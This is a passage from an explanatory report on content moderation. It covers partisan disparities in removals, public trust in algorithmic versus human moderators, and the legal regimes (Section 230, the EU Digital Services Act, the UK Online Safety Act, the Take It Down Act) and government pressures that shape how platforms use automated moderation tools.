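Scattered complaints become a political problem when one group seems to lose more posts than another. This can happen even when the rule is neutral and the software treats everyone alike. Suppose supporters of Party X and Party Y each publish a million posts, and 2% of the posts from X's supporters break a rule, compared with 0.5% from Y's. For both groups, the software catches 80% of violations and wrongly removes 0.1% of posts that break no rule.

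The platform removes 16,980 posts by X's supporters and 4,995 by Y's, so X's supporters can truthfully complain that they lose more than three times as many posts. Y's supporters can truthfully complain that their removals are more than three times as likely to be mistakes, since 995 of them (about 20%) were wrong, compared with 980 (about 6%) of the removals from X's supporters. A tool that made no mistakes would resolve only Y's complaint, because it would still remove four times as many posts by X's supporters as by Y's.

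In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues examined whether something like this explained Twitter's suspensions of conservatives. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), a statement from one researcher's university, describes the study's design. The researchers sampled 9,000 people who had posted an election hashtag in October 2020, half of them #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what each person had shared in the month before the election, and nine months later checked which accounts Twitter had suspended. It had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

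To measure low-quality sharing, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Since conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced group of 970 ordinary Americans. By either set of ratings, Trump supporters shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* adds that the pattern held with only the Republicans' ratings. The balanced group also gave some conservative outlets, including the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail*, fairly high marks, and it put sites such as Before It's News at the bottom.

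The study is strong evidence that a gap in suspensions does not prove bias, but much weaker evidence that Twitter was unbiased. The researchers say they cannot rule out bias. They didn't know why Twitter had suspended any particular account, and linking to a poor news site was not usually an offence. Link quality is therefore a proxy for what the suspended users had done. The nine-month study period also includes January 2021, when Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol. Tech Policy Press reproduces a chart from the paper with a caption describing political orientation as "not a unique predictor" of suspension, so other traits could also account for the gap.

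Critics replied that the ratings were slanted. The *New York Post* attacked the paper as "fake science", according to a column in The Columbian, which answered that the researchers themselves had not judged the sites. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tested the objection more rigorously, using the crowd-sourced notes on X. Any contributor can propose a note on a misleading post, but X publishes it only if users who normally disagree rate it helpful.

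The researchers examined 218,382 notes in English from January 2023 to June 2024. About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that users rated helpful, that share rose to about 70%, or 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. If partisan Democrats had been proposing unfair notes, the requirement for agreement across the partisan divide should have shrunk the gap, but the gap grew. Republicans also did not post more than Democrats in the researchers' random sample of tweets. The researchers had to infer each user's party, mostly from the accounts the user followed, and the gap ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 times when they used only one method of inference at a time.

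This answers most of the objection about raters, but people can also object to the rules. During the pandemic, platforms generally took bodies such as the World Health Organization as their standard of truth. Bhagwat notes that some labelled opposition to mask mandates for children as misinformation, though reasonable people could disagree about it. Even a system that applied such a rule evenly would enforce it mostly against one side. Website ratings also miss misleading stories in respected outlets. An article in Scientific American reports that coverage of rare deaths after vaccination, much of it from outlets like the *Chicago Tribune*, contributed nearly 50 times as much to Americans' hesitancy about Covid vaccines as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. A platform that polices only obscure websites will miss most of that harm, whichever side spreads it.

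Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, studied how more than 13 million Twitter users shared posts by members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared posts that a standard classifier rated as more toxic than those conservatives shared. A platform that enforced its civility rule strictly and its misinformation rule loosely might therefore remove more posts from liberals, who would then have the grievance conservatives have now. Choosing which rules to write and which to enforce most strictly is political, even if the software applies every rule evenly.

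*What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (Macpherson, 2025) reviews eight years of research for Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group. It finds little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more than their conduct warrants. In one 2020 study of YouTube, moderators removed comments more often under right-leaning videos, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for features such as calls to violence and conspiracy theories. The review finds much more evidence that platforms remove too much from people of colour, LGBTQ+ people, religious minorities and women. It is more useful as a guide to the literature than for settling the dispute, because Public Knowledge takes a side and the review wrongly describes the *Nature* study as one about Facebook.

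*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial text moderation services, offers some support. It found that these services remove harmless speech about targeted groups and also fail to remove abuse of them. A gay user could thus lose a post that merely mentions being gay and still see abuse of gay people stay up. The paper also notes that software can inherit human moderators' stereotypes.

Minorities' complaint is that the software makes more mistakes about them than about other people. A firm can check this by reviewing a sample of removals from each group, and it can reduce the gap with better labels. The gap in removals for conservatives seems to come largely from how often people break the rules, so a firm could close it only by changing the rules or enforcing them unequally. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a gap comes from mistakes or from rule-breaking, because platforms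 hold the data. Macpherson notes that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers relied on, and that X restricted access to its data and raised the price.

### Disagreement that survives agreement on the facts

If people objected to removals only because they believed the post, a platform could persuade them with better evidence. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tested whether belief was the only reason in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. In the summer of 2021 they showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each, one that suited the person's own party and one that suited the other, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false. They then asked participants whether the platform should remove each headline, whether removing it would be censorship, and whether they would report it as harmful.

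| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove the headline | 69% | 34% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |

Republicans gave the same answers whichever party a false headline helped. Democrats were somewhat partisan, since 75% wanted to remove false headlines that helped Republicans and 64% wanted to remove those that helped Democrats. Much of that 11-point difference came from Democrats who still believed the headlines that helped their party.

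Respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite the warning, which threatened the design. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only people who rated a headline as inaccurate, and again using only eight headlines that both parties on average rejected. The gap barely changed. People who agree that a headline is false can still disagree widely about what a platform should do about it.

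Removing a false political headline looks like censorship to about two-thirds of Republicans, and leaving it up disappoints about two-thirds of Democrats. Removing equal numbers of false headlines from each side would not help a platform much, because most Republicans object to removal itself. In American politics in 2021, then, complaints about correct removals clearly hurt firms, and greater accuracy could not reduce that harm.

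Those figures may change. Appel and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from deep values or from people copying their party's leaders, and leaders change their minds. In 2003, a Democratic congresswoman warned about censorship by media owners. By 2026, American protesters and Brazil's governing party had both accused Meta of silencing the left. A forecast based on which party complains today may be out of date after an election.

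The subject of the post also matters. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) asked people what to do with hypothetical posts. Respondents chose to remove Holocaust denial in 71% of cases, election denial in 69%, antivaccination claims in 66% and climate change denial in 58%. They were more reluctant to punish the account, and most often chose a warning. Despite the majority support for removal, Appel and colleagues cite a large partisan gap from this work, a 30% difference over Holocaust denial. That gap, too, reflected more than disagreement about the facts.

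Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *Illusory interparty disagreement* that Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed on which hate speech a platform should censor but wrongly believed that they disagreed. A platform may therefore face an outcry over a hate speech rule that most people on both sides would accept, because each side expects the other to abuse it. Agreement is harder to reach on news. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, a politically balanced panel considered 368 articles and chose between removing them, showing them to fewer people and adding a label. On many articles, the panel reached no consensus about any of these actions.

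### Trust in machine and human moderators

Experiments give only partial support to the idea that people accept a decision more readily from a person than from software. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) showed American Facebook users real posts with a randomly assigned decision, and told them that the decision came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to do well, as they do in court. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. In their comments, they often described algorithms as impartial and said they would accept them under human supervision.

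In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans, who again rated experts as more legitimate than ordinary users or an algorithm. They rated large, politically balanced juries that could discuss the case about as legitimate as experts. In an experiment with 2,870 people in three countries, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023) found that bystanders considered algorithmic moderation more transparent than human moderation. A message that only directed users to the platform's guidelines lowered trust.

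People may react differently to losing a post than they say they would in a survey. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025. The removal notices came from a bot, a named volunteer or "modteam", an account that represents all of a community's moderators. Users counted as complying if they neither cut their posting sharply nor kept having posts removed. They were most likely to comply after hearing from a bot, and most likely to go quiet after hearing from the modteam account, which doesn't identify who made the decision.

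The comparison is weaker because Reddit did not assign these notices at random. Communities tend to use bots for routine matters such as a missing tag, which users will usually just add. The researchers also identified bots by the words "bot" or "auto" in the account name. Still, the results make it hard to argue that users resent software so much that a human signature would calm them.

Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School, who previously worked at Facebook and Twitter, studies a different remedy, procedural justice. The theory holds that people accept decisions they dislike if they consider the process fair, meaning that the authority lets them speak, treats everyone alike, respects them and seems to mean well. In the Twitter survey, Katsaros and colleagues asked users whether the removal of their content had these features, whether they agreed with the decision and whether the process was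 fair overall. They then matched the answers with Twitter's record of the users' rule violations over the next 90 days.

Overall fairness was more strongly associated with fair treatment (standardised coefficient 0.52) than with agreement with the decision (0.35). Other things equal, a user one standard deviation higher on fair treatment rated the whole process about half a standard deviation fairer. Feeling respected and understanding the reason for the removal had the closest links to fairness, while the chance to give one's own side had a weaker link.

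Pan and colleagues found the opposite ranking. One reason may be that their participants were judging other people's posts, while the Twitter users were judging their own treatment. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the result, because someone who agrees that "Twitter treated me with respect" will almost automatically agree that the process was fair, as both answers express the same general feeling. Only 5.6% of the users who saw the invitation began the survey, so the angriest users may be underrepresented or overrepresented.

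Users who felt fairly treated were only slightly less likely to break a rule again (coefficient −0.05), and the whole model explained 3% of the variation in reoffending. Past violations predicted reoffending better than feeling fairly treated did. Fair treatment was not randomly assigned, so even this small link might exist because calmer users both feel fairly treated and behave well.

A later study found no such link on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of lecture notes on that study by Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler (2025), reports a coefficient of −0.032 between perceived fairness and later removals, which is indistinguishable from zero. Users who felt fairly treated visited a little more often (0.047) and reported more posts. The process and the outcome mattered about equally to them. About a third of the users who had lost a post didn't remember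 it, so their opinions of how Nextdoor treated them can't be very reliable.

Katsaros, Kim and Tyler review the research and argue that an automated system can also offer explanations and a hearing, since neither requires a human. On Reddit, though, Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations and direct personal address reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire after a serious violation. In those cases, messages that stressed the good of the community did better. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstance they tested held up after correction for chance, so no single one is a sound basis for a script.

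None of these studies randomly assigned which users could appeal, so we don't know whether appeals calm the users who lose them. Appeals are worth having anyway because they correct some wrongful removals. Explanations probably reduce some of the anger, but Pan's results suggest that they can't make up for a decision the user thinks is wrong.

### Testing the no-win claim

Firms and sympathetic writers sometimes say that a platform will be criticized whatever it does. Human moderation has brought Meta lawsuits. Selena Scola, who reviewed posts for Facebook in California, sued in 2018 over the psychological harm of the work, and the company settled for $52 million. Daniel Motaung, a moderator in Kenya, later sued Meta and its contractor Sama. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence notes that many companies turned to algorithms partly to depend less on such workers and to save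 money. Automation then drew complaints about shrinking review teams and decisions that no person would answer for.

Volunteer moderators are open to criticism too. In 2020, as Americans argued over protests and riots, a Nextdoor executive told the company's volunteer moderators that it would be hard to restrain the discussion "without being perceived as taking sides", according to Techdirt. The executive advised them to keep neighbours civil without restricting the subject. Some scholars object to automation in principle. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, published in *Big Data & Society*, argues that even if software could moderate well, "it is not clear that we should" use it.

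But people who criticise human moderation are often not asking for software. Scola's lawsuit was about injury at work, which an employer can reduce with shorter shifts, counselling and tools that blur images. Likewise, a critic of automation may want only a working appeals process. Complaints that seem contradictory in headlines can be compatible demands for a firm to spend more.

Many complaints have nothing to do with politics or values. In New Public's *Social media punishment does not need to be a Kafkaesque nightmare*, a writer describes losing a TikTok account used mostly for watching videos. TikTok replied with a form letter citing its youth safety policy, which left the writer wondering whether the company was alleging something horrible. TikTok could have resolved the complaint by stating what the violation was, or by restoring the account if there was none.

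The Arabic removals of 2021 are a better test, because the conflict is so divisive that no policy would have pleased both sides. Users began writing Arabic in an ancient script without dots that year so that the software couldn't read it. Yet the outside report that Meta commissioned afterwards made 21 recommendations, and the company agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part. Facebook had also been deleting posts because they contained *shahid*, an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". It said in July 2024 that it had lifted that ban, except for posts that broke another rule. So at least part of the grievance concerned a blunt rule that the firm itself later decided it could do without.

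A firm that says it will be criticized whatever it does should be able to show what share of the complaints is justified. It could have people outside the moderation team judge a random sample against the written rules, then publish the result. On the invented platform, half the complaints about Tool B's removals come from people who broke no rule, compared with 13% for Tool C. The owner of Tool C could fairly say that most of its critics would object to any removal. If the owner of Tool B said the same, it would be excusing about 70,000 reported mistakes a day.

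## Checking what the law and governments will do in response

A firm has to check whether a moderation tool would change what it is legally responsible for, because courts and governments can fine it or order it to change its service. In New York, for about nine months in 1995 and 1996, screening posts could make an online service liable for the ones it missed.

### Prodigy, CompuServe and the penalty for looking

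In the early 1990s CompuServe sold subscribers access to news services and discussion forums. A business sued CompuServe for defamation over Rumorville, a newsletter carried on a forum that a contractor ran. In October 1991 a federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe. *The CompuServe Case* (Godwin, 1992) explains that the court treated CompuServe as a bookshop, which can't read every book it stocks and so answers only for libels it knew about or had reason to know about. A publisher, by contrast, reviews everything before printing it and so has to answer for a libel. Godwin noted in passing that the reasoning would not cover Prodigy, a rival service whose users could not post freely.

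Prodigy marketed itself to families and had at least two million subscribers, who posted 60,000 messages a day. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on its Money Talk board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed criminal fraud in a share offering. The brokerage sued for $200 million, according to RCFP's *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace* (1995). In May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain, a trial judge, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper.

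The ruling, which Computer underground Digest (1995) reprinted, distinguishes Prodigy from CompuServe in two ways. Prodigy told the public that it controlled what appeared on its boards. It also enforced that control through "Board Leaders", who could delete messages, and a program that screened every message for offensive language. Ain thought it did not matter that the control was incomplete.

That last point was the dangerous one for automated moderation. On the invented platform, Tool B misses 300,000 violations a day, and under Ain's ruling its owner would be liable for any libel among them, as a newspaper would be. With no tool, a million violations would stay up, but the owner would be liable only for libel it knew or should have known about. However accurate the tool became, it would not be legally safer than no tool unless it caught every violation.

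In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Ain of the Supreme Court of New York anticipated the objection that services would simply stop moderating. He replied that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra liability. That might have worked for a subscription service with a few million members, but it is less plausible for a free service whose liability grows with the number of posts.

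The founders of Stratton Oakmont later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. A service that deleted the Money Talk posts to be safe would have removed a fair warning to investors.

### What Section 230 removed and what it left

Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* describes it as an attempt to undo the Prodigy ruling. One of the law's stated aims is to remove disincentives to develop and use filtering technology, particularly filters for parents to use (U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*).

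Section 230 gives services two main protections. The first is that a service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, which covers most missed violations. The second is that a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its protection even after it has been notified of a libel. In the threshold formula, Section 230 removes most of the legal risk of both kinds of error in the United States but leaves the political and reputational risk.

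Chris Cox, who sponsored Section 230 as a congressman, thinks that without it responsible moderation would shrink a great deal or disappear (*Section 230 Retrospective*, 2022). He is defending his own work, and his fear rests largely on one trial judge's ruling that other courts might not have followed. Still, the ruling did give firms a reason to moderate less, and a cautious lawyer would have advised them accordingly.

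Section 230 has never covered federal criminal law, copyright or communications privacy, and in 2018 Congress excluded some sex trafficking claims. In those areas, what a firm knows can again matter. The clearest case is child abuse material. *Reporting requirements of providers*, in the U.S. Code, requires a firm to report apparent child abuse images to the national clearing house once it has "actual knowledge" of them, but does not require it to search for them. A service with 100 million or more monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000, and up to $1 million for each later failure. Firms must also keep the reported material for a year.

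A firm that scans therefore takes on duties and risks fines that a firm that never scans can mostly avoid. Yet big platforms do scan, and the clearing house received 20.5 million reports in 2024. A reputation for hosting these images would hurt a firm far more than a fine. Congress also has a reason not to require scanning. If it did, defendants could argue that the firm had searched on behalf of the police without a warrant, and a court might throw out the evidence.

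A Senate bill, S. 1829, would let victims sue platforms that "knowingly or recklessly" host child abuse material, according to Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker*. A jury might consider it reckless to refuse to use an inexpensive, accurate scanner, so under the bill, not scanning would no longer be the safe choice for platforms.

### The EU's rules on automation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps a version of the bookshop rule. Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), a platform is not liable for an illegal post until it knows about the post, and must then act quickly to remove it or block access. A user's report counts as knowledge if a diligent firm could see that the post was illegal without detailed legal study.

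Article 7 addresses the Prodigy problem. A firm does not lose its protection solely because it searches for illegal content, provided that it does so diligently and in good faith. Article 8 forbids any general duty to monitor what users post. But Article 7's protection does not extend to what the firm learns from searching. If a reviewer opens a flagged post and sees that it is plainly illegal, the firm knows about it. The article leaves open whether a classifier's score could count as knowledge. A firm that removes posts at 0.95 and stores every score from 0.7 upwards has a list of posts that it suspected and left up, which a claimant's lawyer would want as evidence.

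Under several other articles, a firm must describe its use of algorithmic decisions in its terms and, at least once a year, publish indicators of its automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. When it removes, hides or demotes a post, other than bulk commercial spam, it must give the author specific reasons and say whether software detected the post or took part in the decision. Users then have at least six months to appeal for free, and qualified staff must supervise the appeal decisions, which may not be made solely by automated means. Constantin reports that Meta users could appeal only to more AI, which would be a breach if this were true of users in the EU. Small firms are exempt from many of these duties.

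The error-rate rule is weaker than it sounds because the article doesn't specify which measure to use. Tool A's owner could truthfully publish its 99.9% accuracy and leave out its precision, which a regulator or reporter would need, preferably broken down by language and type of rule.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions are not binding. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees, and if the platform wins, it usually can't recover its own. Suppose one removal in a thousand on the invented platform went to such a body at €100 a case. Tool B's owner would pay about €80,000 a day, nearly nine-tenths of it for disputes over correct removals. A large firm can afford that, but it adds a small legal cost to correct removals, which the simple threshold rule treated as free.

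The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for a company with Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. Fines so far have been much smaller. The first, issued to X on December 5, 2025, was €120 million. Pingen's (2026) *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists breaches of transparency duties, including a misleading "blue checkmark" and an unreliable archive of advertisements, but no failure to remove posts. X appealed in February 2026, supported by ADF International (2026), a legal campaign group that calls the DSA a "censorship law". By late September the US government had announced that it would join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The censorship charge is weak against this fine but stronger against the act's wider powers, since a possible fine of 6%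 of turnover gives firms a strong reason to delete a borderline post after a complaint.

On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made binding Meta's promises to simplify reports and appeals on Facebook and Instagram, and gave the company four months to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content and will now need at most two. On December 3, the Commission provisionally concluded in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, including detecting the fake accounts that post them in bulk. It wants "proactive and reactive measures" to find these advertisements.

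Although the law bans a general duty to monitor, the largest platforms must still assess and reduce serious risks on their services. The Commission evidently thinks this requires them to detect scams. Meta can still reply before any final decision.

### Duties to detect and remove in the UK and the US

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content since March 17, 2025, and to protect children from some legal content since July 25, 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a firm up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Under its code of practice, large services at risk of hosting child abuse images, and file-sharing services of any size, should use hash matching. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending this to terrorist material and to intimate images shared without consent.

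The act also requires a firm to treat a post as illegal if the information reasonably available to the firm gives it "reasonable grounds to infer" that the post is illegal. A criminal court would need much stronger evidence to convict the author. Platforms must also take free expression into account, but a fine for leaving illegal content up is easier to imagine than one for removing too much.

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable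 for doing so, and does not have to offer the poster an appeal.

Suppose the FTC penalises one failure in a thousand, so that ignoring a valid request costs the firm about $53 on average, and a wrongful removal costs it $1 in complaints. To minimise its costs, the firm should then remove any reported image with more than a 1/54 chance, or about 2%, of really being covered by the law. For victims, this is much better than writing to a platform for weeks. But such a low threshold also invites false requests against satire or news, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself.

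| Law | Must the firm search? | What creates the duty to act | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child abuse reporting law | No | Actual knowledge | $1 million per repeat failure |
| US Take It Down Act | Only for copies of a reported image | A valid request | $53,088 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act | No general duty, but the largest platforms must reduce serious risks | Knowledge, including from a user's report | 6% of worldwide turnover |
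| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, for some content on some services | Reasonable grounds to infer illegality | 10% of worldwide revenue, or £18 million if greater |

### Pressure to remove more

Governments also pressure firms without passing laws, sometimes by threatening to pass them. The best-documented US case of pressure to remove posts concerns Covid-19. In July 2021 President Biden said that platforms were "killing people" by carrying vaccine misinformation, a remark he softened days later. White House staff were emailing the companies at the time to ask why particular posts were still up, and the White House said it was reviewing whether platforms should be legally liable.

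In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months to remove Covid content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but wrote that the decisions had been Meta's own. The emails confirm that the pressure happened, but the letter is weaker evidence of how much difference it made, because Zuckerberg sent it to a friendly committee ten weeks before an election.

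Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued over the same contacts. In July 2023 a district judge ordered much of the federal government to stop them, and an appeals court narrowed the order. On June 26, 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court threw out the order by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that the government caused particular removals, and it did not rule on whether officials had coerced anyone. It noted that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and that some had begun restricting the plaintiffs before officials wrote to the companies. The three dissenters thought that at least one plaintiff had shown enough to sue, and that Facebook had behaved like a company afraid of what the White House might do.

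A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech. The law is therefore clear in principle, but it is almost useless to a user who cannot prove why a post disappeared. Outsiders have the same difficulty proving that a firm dropped a tool out of fear.

A 2017 German law required large networks to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. Critics said it encouraged networks to delete too much, because they faced no comparable fine for removing lawful posts. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the law.

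### Pressure to remove less

Trump signed an executive order against platform "censorship" on May 28, 2020, two days after Twitter attached a fact-check to his posts about postal voting. Biden revoked it a year later. In 2021 Florida banned large platforms from suspending candidates, with fines of up to $250,000 a day, and Texas barred them from removing posts because of their viewpoint.

Both laws reached the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice*. On July 1, 2024, the Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws might apply to. The majority also wrote that selecting and arranging posts for a feed is expression, and that a state may not interfere with it just to produce a better balance of views. This is the strongest legal protection a moderating platform has in the US, and it covers correct removals that anger politicians.

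Constitutional protection may cover moderation by software less well. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked what would happen if a platform's owners used an AI tool and just told it to remove hateful content. If the model decides what is hateful, perhaps no person has made an expressive choice for the Constitution to protect. A firm that writes a detailed rule and checks the model's decisions against it presumably has a better claim to protection than one that only gives the model a category name.

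The ruling also creates a legal risk for platforms. In August 2024 a federal appeals court reasoned in *Anderson v. TikTok* that if a feed is the platform's own speech, Section 230 does not protect its recommendations, because the law covers only other people's speech. Another appeals court took a different view in 2025. Neither case was about removing posts, but a firm's lawyers would want to avoid telling one court that the feed is its own speech and another that it isn't.

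Since *Moody*, pressure on American platforms has come mostly by other routes. On February 20, 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into "tech censorship", asking users whose accounts or posts had been restricted to come forward and taking comments until May 21. The FTC can't order a platform to carry a post, but it can pursue deceptive practices. A platform that promises neutral enforcement but applies its rules unevenly might be open to such a claim, which gives a firm a reason to keep records of how its software applies the rules.

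Trump had also sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in July 2021 for suspending his accounts after the attack on the Capitol. The suits looked legally weak because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A federal judge dismissed the Twitter case on that ground in May 2022. The companies still settled after Trump returned to office.

| Company | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
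| Meta | January 2025 | $25 million |
| X | February 2025 | about $10 million |
| YouTube | September 2025 | $24.5 million |

Meta and YouTube admitted no wrongdoing. Meta probably settled to improve relations with a president who could influence its antitrust case and its dealings with Europe, since firms that are winning a lawsuit seldom pay $25 million to end it. It could also have paid just to be rid of the lawsuit, as the payment equals about 80 minutes of its 2024 revenue. Executives, not software, decided to suspend these accounts, so the settlements are only indirect evidence about automated moderation. They do suggest how much a firm can end up paying for a wrongful, or merely unwelcome, action against one very prominent account.

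The State Department has used visa restrictions against individuals. On May 28, 2025, it announced restrictions on foreign officials it considers responsible for censoring Americans. In July it revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had blocked X in Brazil. On December 23, less than three weeks after the fine on X, it imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Two days later, a judge temporarily blocked the detention of one of the campaigners, Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lives in the US. Also in December, Reuters reported that the department had sent a cable instructing consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. Platforms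 hire many people with that experience from abroad.

The same administration has also sought removals. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said that Facebook had taken down a group used to track immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company. Officials of both parties have objected to government pressure on platforms over some posts and applied it over others.

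### One insult in Austria and America

In 2016 a Facebook user in Austria shared an article about the Green party's refugee policy and called its leader, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a "corrupt oaf" and a "lousy traitor". An Austrian court found the post unlawful and ordered Facebook to take it down, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. US courts would almost certainly treat the same words about a politician as protected opinion.

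Facebook would defy a court by leaving the post up in Austria, but it would break no American law by deleting the post everywhere, because Section 230 and *Moody* protect that decision. In August 2025, however, the FTC's chairman warned more than a dozen technology companies, including Meta, that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign laws such as the DSA and the Online Safety Act might count as an unfair or deceptive practice.

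Blocking the post only in Austria is usually a workable compromise. The DSA requires authorities to limit an order's territory to what is strictly necessary. In this case, however, the EU's highest court ruled in October 2019 that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide. Nor does it prevent an order that covers posts with an equivalent meaning, as long as the platform can find them with automated tools and need not judge each one afresh. Blocking by country does not satisfy a worldwide order, so the firm has to choose which government to offend.

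Software makes the order easier to carry out, but it can also remove the wrong posts. A filter that looks for "corrupt oaf" next to the politician's name will remove a newspaper's report of the judgment along with the insult. An LLM could often tell the two apart, but as tools improve, a court has less reason to accept that finding equivalent posts is too difficult.

### Does responsibility for speech give firms power over it?

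Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues that when companies get better tools, they tend to become obliged to use them. The argument appears in a chapter of Langvardt and Hurwitz's *Platform Governance* (2024) as the "Reverse Spider-Man Principle": with great responsibility comes great power. If the law or public opinion holds a company responsible for what its customers do, the company has to watch and discipline them, which gives it power over them that people may not want it to have.

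Volokh draws on cases outside social media. In the early twentieth century, some American courts refused to make telephone companies cut off suspected bookmakers, reasoning that a phone company should not be a censor of morals. California's highest court declined to make landlords liable for renting to gang members. It expected that liability would lead landlords to turn away families whose ethnicity, clothes or teenage sons made them look suspicious.

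Volokh thinks many companies, when left alone, avoid policing customers. Policing costs money, and mistakes bring bad publicity that can drive away far more customers than the few the company ejects. It also invites accusations of discrimination. Banning one group brings demands to ban the next, whereas a company with a flat policy of not policing can refuse all such demands on the same grounds. Even customers who follow the rules dislike being watched, and a rival can advertise that it doesn't judge anyone. Apart from cost, these are mostly political and reputational risks that might lead a platform to hold back a moderation tool. Volokh argues for these reasons but does not measure how often they determine what companies do.

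Cheaper technology weakens that restraint. American employers have long had to take reasonable care in hiring. Until at least the late 1960s, reasonable care did not include nationwide criminal record checks because they cost too much. The legal standard has stayed the same, but the checks are now cheap and many employers feel obliged to run them, which makes it much harder for people with convictions to find work. Security cameras followed a similar course. If courts judged platforms by reasonable care, they would soon expect a careful firm to use a model that could read each post for a fraction of a cent.

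History only partly supports Volokh's argument that making firms responsible for users' speech gives them power over it. Volokh writes that platforms moderated lightly under Section 230 until social and congressional pressure grew in the mid-2010s. But Prodigy screened posts in the early 1990s because it thought families would pay for that, and Facebook was deleting nude photos by 2009. Firms also moderate for commercial reasons, so removing their responsibility would not remove their power. Volokh accepts that the argument doesn't settle whether firms should be held responsible, and presents their added power as a drawback to weigh.

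In the same book, Gus Hurwitz in effect replies that every platform has to filter, because past a certain volume each extra post, even a harmless one, makes the others harder to find. On that view, a platform that doesn't filter gives power to whoever posts the most. Hurwitz would keep the liability shield only for platforms that use "reasonable best-available technology", which he expects most already do. The law professor Franks (2024), testifying to Congress, compared Section 230 to the state "Good Samaritan" laws that protect people who stop to help a stranger. The comparison supports a similar condition, since Section 230, unlike those laws, also protects a platform that does nothing.

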